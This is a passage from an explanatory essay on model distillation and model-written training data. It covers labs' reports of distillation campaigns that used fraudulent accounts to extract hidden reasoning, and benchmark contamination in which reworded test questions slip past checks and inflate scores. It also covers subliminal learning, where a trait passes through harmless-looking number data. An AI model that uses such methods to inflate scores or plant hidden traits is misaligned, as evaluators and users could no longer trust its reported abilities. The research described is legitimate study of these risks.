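The student's writing also resembled R1's. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares the words that models use on AIME problems and finds that a distilled model shares R1's frequent use of logical connectors and of expressions that sound like a person thinking. According to *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), Lippmann and Yang showed in 2025 that copied style accounts for a significant part of the reasoning gains from distillation, and that copying surface features is enough to improve reasoning drastically.

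That finding makes the old contrast between style and ability less clear. For the 2023 chatbots, style meant lists, length and a confident tone, which don't correct factual errors. For a reasoning model, style includes working through a problem in steps. The model can use each step it writes to produce the next, so this style can help it answer more questions correctly.

Students do not necessarily learn when to use these habits. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) examines how much students of R1 write on problems of different difficulty. Their overall pattern of effort matches R1's, but the correlation across individual problems is only 0.32. They write about 2.44 times as much as their base models on both easy and hard problems.

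Distillation can also improve a model's final answers without improving its reasoning. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 1,273 medical exam questions from 72.9% to 76.3%, but the model's written reasoning contained more errors. The AI judges that graded the reasoning steps often disagreed, but the error rate rose by 9.8 percentage points even on steps where two of them agreed. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a student's headline score cannot show that it kept the teacher's other abilities.

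In the most recent direct test, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a student model's accuracy on olympiad mathematics rose from 40% to 76.5%. Only about 15% of that gain came from learning the required answer format. Format is a narrow part of style, so the rest may still come partly from copied habits of reasoning. But the model did answer more problems correctly, an improvement the Berkeley student models did not show.

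### Laboratories' complaints about distillation

Gudibande and colleagues had called imitation a moderate concern for companies, but by 2026 the leading laboratories were treating it as a serious threat. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

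According to Anthropic, the companies mainly targeted coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, it had Claude grade answers, which can provide rewards for reinforcement learning. This grading resembles the feedback method that the Berkeley team had not tested.

Other laboratories made similar complaints. Google described a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and in a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On September 30, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt, first seen in July, to extract the model reasoning it hides from users.

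Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further in a joint cybersecurity advisory published in September 2026. They named six companies, called distillation the core of their development strategy and said that DeepSeek had used it to train R1. If so, models trained on R1's answers learned partly, and indirectly, from American models. China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations lacked a factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

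The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic, for example, used its statement to argue for controls on chip exports. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the accused companies' models improved. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, concludes that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. It estimates that the other two companies could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to make a meaningful difference. That is at least 1,000 times the size of the Berkeley team's largest dataset. The exchanges were also concentrated on a few skills, and targeted imitation of that kind had already worked in 2023.

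Even so, Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese models. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model unexpectedly makes a student worse. Large-scale reinforcement learning also requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which a company can't collect from someone else's model.

Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. *Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes a defence that changes the teacher's writing style when it detects a suspicious request. The answer stays correct, but the change in style disrupts the student's learning.

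## How accurate and how clean is instruction data written by models?

Self-Instruct's filters can't identify wrong answers. To estimate how often the generated answers were right, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 200 of the 52,445 instructions, with one instance of each. One author checked every instance. The margins of error below are based on the sample size.

| Question | Yes | Margin of error (95%) |
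| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% | ±4 points |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% | ±6 points |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% | ±7 points |
| Are all three valid? | 54% | ±7 points |

The share of fully valid instances in the whole dataset was probably between 47% and 61%. That range accounts only for sampling error. Only one person labelled the instances, so we can't tell how much the figures depend on that person's judgement. When two authors graded responses for the same paper's human evaluation, they agreed only moderately.

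Wrong answers were the most common fault, but some of them resulted from bad questions. Between 71% and 79% of the sampled instances had both a valid instruction and a suitable input, so GPT-3 answered roughly 68% to 76% of those correctly.

Wang and colleagues thought the data was still useful because most of the faulty instances were partly correct or at least in the right format. This fits the finding that a modest amount of tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond. An example that names the wrong capital still teaches the model to answer the question with a city and then stop. The errors probably did some harm, though, since GPT-3 improved further when it was tuned on outputs that InstructGPT-003 had rewritten. The rewriting also changed answers that were already right, so the improvement can't be attributed to fixing errors alone.

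The audit covers a base model from 2020. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models generate their own training data, describes data from current models as highly competitive with human-curated data, and sometimes better on specialised reasoning tasks.

Besides accuracy and weak gains on rare tasks, Wang and colleagues worried that the method might work best for large models, which would exclude researchers without much computing power. They noted that tuning on human-written data also helps larger models more. They also worried that the loop could amplify stereotypes and slurs. They had seen a milder problem of this kind when GPT-3 had difficulty producing balanced labels, which they attributed to its existing biases. They left these questions to later work and generated data only with the largest GPT-3.

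### Filtering the data or starting from human text

Wang and colleagues suggested improving the data by having people correct it or training a model to select the better examples. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tried a cheaper version of the second idea on Alpaca's data, which came from a stronger model than GPT-3 but still contained errors. They asked ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of all 52,002 examples from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. The other 82% weren't necessarily wrong, since a threshold of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 examples.

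The team then tuned LLaMA on the smaller set with Alpaca's training script. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter version with an Alpaca of the same size on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than the filtered one, so the benefit came from the selection, not the smaller size.

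Filtering helped less on benchmarks. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on three tests by only 0.1 to 0.6 points, and lowered its MMLU score from 47.9 to 46.1. Filtering seems to have made the answers more appealing without adding much knowledge or reasoning ability.

ChatGPT also graded human writing harshly, giving only 2,996 of the roughly 15,000 Dolly examples a score of 4.5 or more. Either much of the human-written data was poor, or ChatGPT gave higher scores to answers like its own. On all four benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on those 2,996 examples beat one trained on all of Dolly, which gives the first explanation some support.

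At Meta, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, reversed the usual division of labour. They took the answers from human-written web pages and had a model write only the instructions:

1. They started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, and tuned LLaMA to predict the instruction from the answer.
2. This model wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 passages from the web.
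3. A second LLaMA, tuned on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, rated each new pair on a five-point scale.
4. The team tuned a new model on the best pairs and the original 3,200, then had it rate all the candidates again. After this second round they kept 41,821 pairs, about 8%.

Training on unrated pairs did not improve the model, however many the team added, but adding more of the best-rated pairs kept improving it. The second result is evidence against LIMA's suggestion that a small number of good examples is enough. GPT-4 rated the 65-billion-parameter model's answers above text-davinci-003's 84% of the time, compared with 63% for LIMA's. The 65-billion-parameter model gained about four points on MMLU but lost about four on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects.

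Like Self-Instruct, backtranslation is self-training without a stronger teacher. Humans wrote its answers, so it avoids GPT-3's particular mistakes. But web pages contain errors too, and a model's quality ratings do not verify the facts in them.

*Tulu 3* (2024) also checked where its data came from. It rejected ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's conversations, because users had never agreed to let anyone train models on what they shared. Other datasets had absorbed parts of ShareGPT, so *Tulu 3* also removed the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback and left out HelpSteer2, whose prompts drew on ShareGPT.

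To keep GPT-4o from repeating itself when generating new synthetic data, the Tülu 3 team gave it short descriptions of different people, such as a machine-learning researcher, and asked for a problem suited to each. The team used about 250,000 of these descriptions. Self-Instruct had instead rejected instructions with similar wording.

### Test questions in the training data

Even accurate data with a clear origin can make a model look better than it is if the data contains test questions. The SuperNI team guarded against this by dropping training tasks that shared a source dataset with a test task. Otherwise, a model might have trained on the same passages it later saw in the test under a different instruction. In the multilingual experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on 1,271 of the 1,462 tasks that were not in the test set.

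That rule can't control what data a company has already used to train a closed model, so Self-Instruct left OpenAI's newer models out of its SuperNI comparison.

The Tülu 3 team counted a test question as matching a training prompt if eight-token sequences found in both covered more than half of the question's tokens. It treated a dataset as contaminated if its prompts matched more than 2% of the questions in any test. The team had to remove 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a set of mathematics problems, to clean it. Repeated rounds of cleaning slightly lowered the model's scores, perhaps because some of the earlier gains came from leaked questions, or because the cleaning also removed useful examples.

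A reworded question can pass this kind of check. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a model rewrite whole tests and trained 13-billion-parameter models on the results. When the team tested a search for matching ten-word sequences on a set of rewritten questions, it found none of them.

| Test | Model | Original score | After training on the reworded test |
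| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 36.0 | 81.1 |

This is a worst case, since the models trained on a version of every question, with 16 passes through them for MMLU. To find out what happens in practice, Yang and colleagues searched real datasets for the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, then used GPT-4 to check whether any of them was the same problem.

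One of the datasets was CodeAlpaca, about 20,000 programming examples that text-davinci-003 generated using the Self-Instruct method. It contained rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems, or 12.8%. The task in one example is to write a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, which is also a HumanEval problem. This can happen without anyone copying the test, since the problem may have been in text-davinci-003's training data, or the model may have produced a common exercise.

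Human-written code has the same problem. A sample of 500,000 items from The Stack, a collection of public code, contained rewordings of 31 HumanEval problems. But CodeAlpaca, which is one twenty-fifth the size of that sample, contained rewordings of 21, making the reworded problems about 17 times as concentrated.

If a model could already solve 30% of the 21 problems, learning the rest from CodeAlpaca would raise its HumanEval score by roughly nine points. That is far less than in the worst case above, but more than many of the differences between models in the 2023 studies. The first Tülu study used CodeAlpaca to train some of its models, so their HumanEval scores may be inflated.

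The Tülu 3 team tried searching by meaning to catch reworded questions, but found it hard to tell them apart from different questions on the same subject. It went back to matching sequences of tokens, so some reworded questions may remain in its data.

A synthetic dataset can also resemble a test without containing any of its questions. IFEval tests whether models obey precise constraints, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o generate nearly 30,000 instructions covering 25 types of constraint from IFEval. When the team left out all the data based on descriptions of people, which includes these instructions, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. The higher score reflects a real skill, but that skill may not carry over to other constraints. The team set aside a separate test, IFEval-OOD, and didn't look at its scores during development.

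### Faults that spread from model to model

Model collapse is the gradual decline of models that train repeatedly on their own output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data, and cites 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues on the risks of synthetic data.

For example, suppose 1% of human texts have some unusual feature, and a model reproduces this share perfectly. If the next model trains on 100 of its texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them has the feature. That model then has no examples to learn the feature from, and neither do later models that train only on its output.

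The example assumes that each generation of synthetic data replaces the previous data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse doesn't occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data, because the original examples remain available. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulating synthetic data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data. It also describes work that avoids collapse by adding a small proportion of synthetic data, taken only from the latest model, to the real data.

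Self-Instruct carries little risk of this kind of collapse. The same untuned GPT-3 generated all the data, the team trained it on that data only once, and people wrote most of the examples in each prompt used to generate new tasks. The concern applies more to repeated rounds of self-training and to future base models whose web data includes a growing share of model-written text.

Subliminal learning can spread a fault through data that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. In one, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Student models trained only on the numbers sometimes picked up the fondness for cats. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and other researchers found it in one of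 Google's Gemma models. Checking each example for accuracy would not catch this, because none of the examples mention cats.

It's unclear how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, the risk depends on how a student model is trained as well as on its data. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its tuning service works, so the paper studies only open models and can't directly explain the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

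### Khashabi's later work on judging answers

If a model could recognise its own mistakes, it could filter its own training data. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), with Khashabi as last author, tested whether models can do this. Each of 14 models produced several answers to a question and then chose the best one. The team compared the average score of the chosen answers with that of answers picked at random. If a model is better at judging than at answering, its choices should score higher.

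In 54 of 56 comparisons, covering mathematics, factual questions, truthfulness and general instructions, the models' choices were not reliably better than random ones, and some were worse. On GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 42.5% with random choices and 36.6% with its own choices. Jiang and colleagues concluded that their results "raise concerns about the potential for LLM self-improvement".

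The experiment may understate what models can do. The strongest models did slightly better with their own choices than with random picks on nearly every task, though most of the individual differences were too small to be statistically reliable. These models also had little room to improve. GPT-4-turbo's random picks were right on 93.6% of the GSM8K problems, so most of its sets of answers probably contained few mistakes to avoid. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

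The result also doesn't contradict the success of instruction backtranslation. Web passages vary much more in quality than several answers from one model to the same question, so the bad ones are easier to reject. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with more obviously wrong ones, the models chose better. The original Self-Instruct doesn't depend on a model's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, because its filters are fixed rules.

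Khashabi and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins returned to the problem in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026). They train a strong student model on answers from a weaker teacher model. Using questions with known answers, they first train a small separate network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is right, rather than asking the teacher itself. They then apply the network to questions from other datasets and keep only the answers it rates most likely to be correct.

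The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. For each student model, all the trained versions used the same number of examples.

| Student | Teacher | Before training | Random teacher answers | Selected teacher answers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-1B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
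| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Training OLMo2-13B on correct answers raised its accuracy by 7.4 points, and training it on selected answers raised it by 7.1, or 96% as much. Random answers from the same teacher produced only 12% of the gain from correct answers. Selection mattered much less for Qwen3-14B, which got most of the available improvement from random answers.

The first row shows self-training, in which OLMo2-1B learned from its own answers. Training on a random selection of them raised its score by almost six points, even though many were presumably wrong. Training on correct answers helped only slightly more. As with the Self-Instruct data, much of the benefit may come from learning how to respond.

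The two papers are compatible because a model's activations can contain information about whether an answer is right even if the model can't use it when asked. In a chess experiment, a Qwen3-0.6B student solved 15.5% of puzzles after training on answers that the network selected from its own output. When the model chose answers by stating its confidence, the student solved 7.3%, less than the 10.6% it solved with random selection.

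The method needs some questions with known answers, and it worked less well when the network was applied to a different kind of task, such as going from multiple-choice questions to chess. Its tests also have answers a program can check, unlike many requests in Self-Instruct or Alpaca. Uzunoğlu and colleagues list synthetic data among the sources they have not yet tested. They expect the approach to make capable models cheaper to train where correct answers are scarce, but warn that automatic selection could amplify the teacher's biases.
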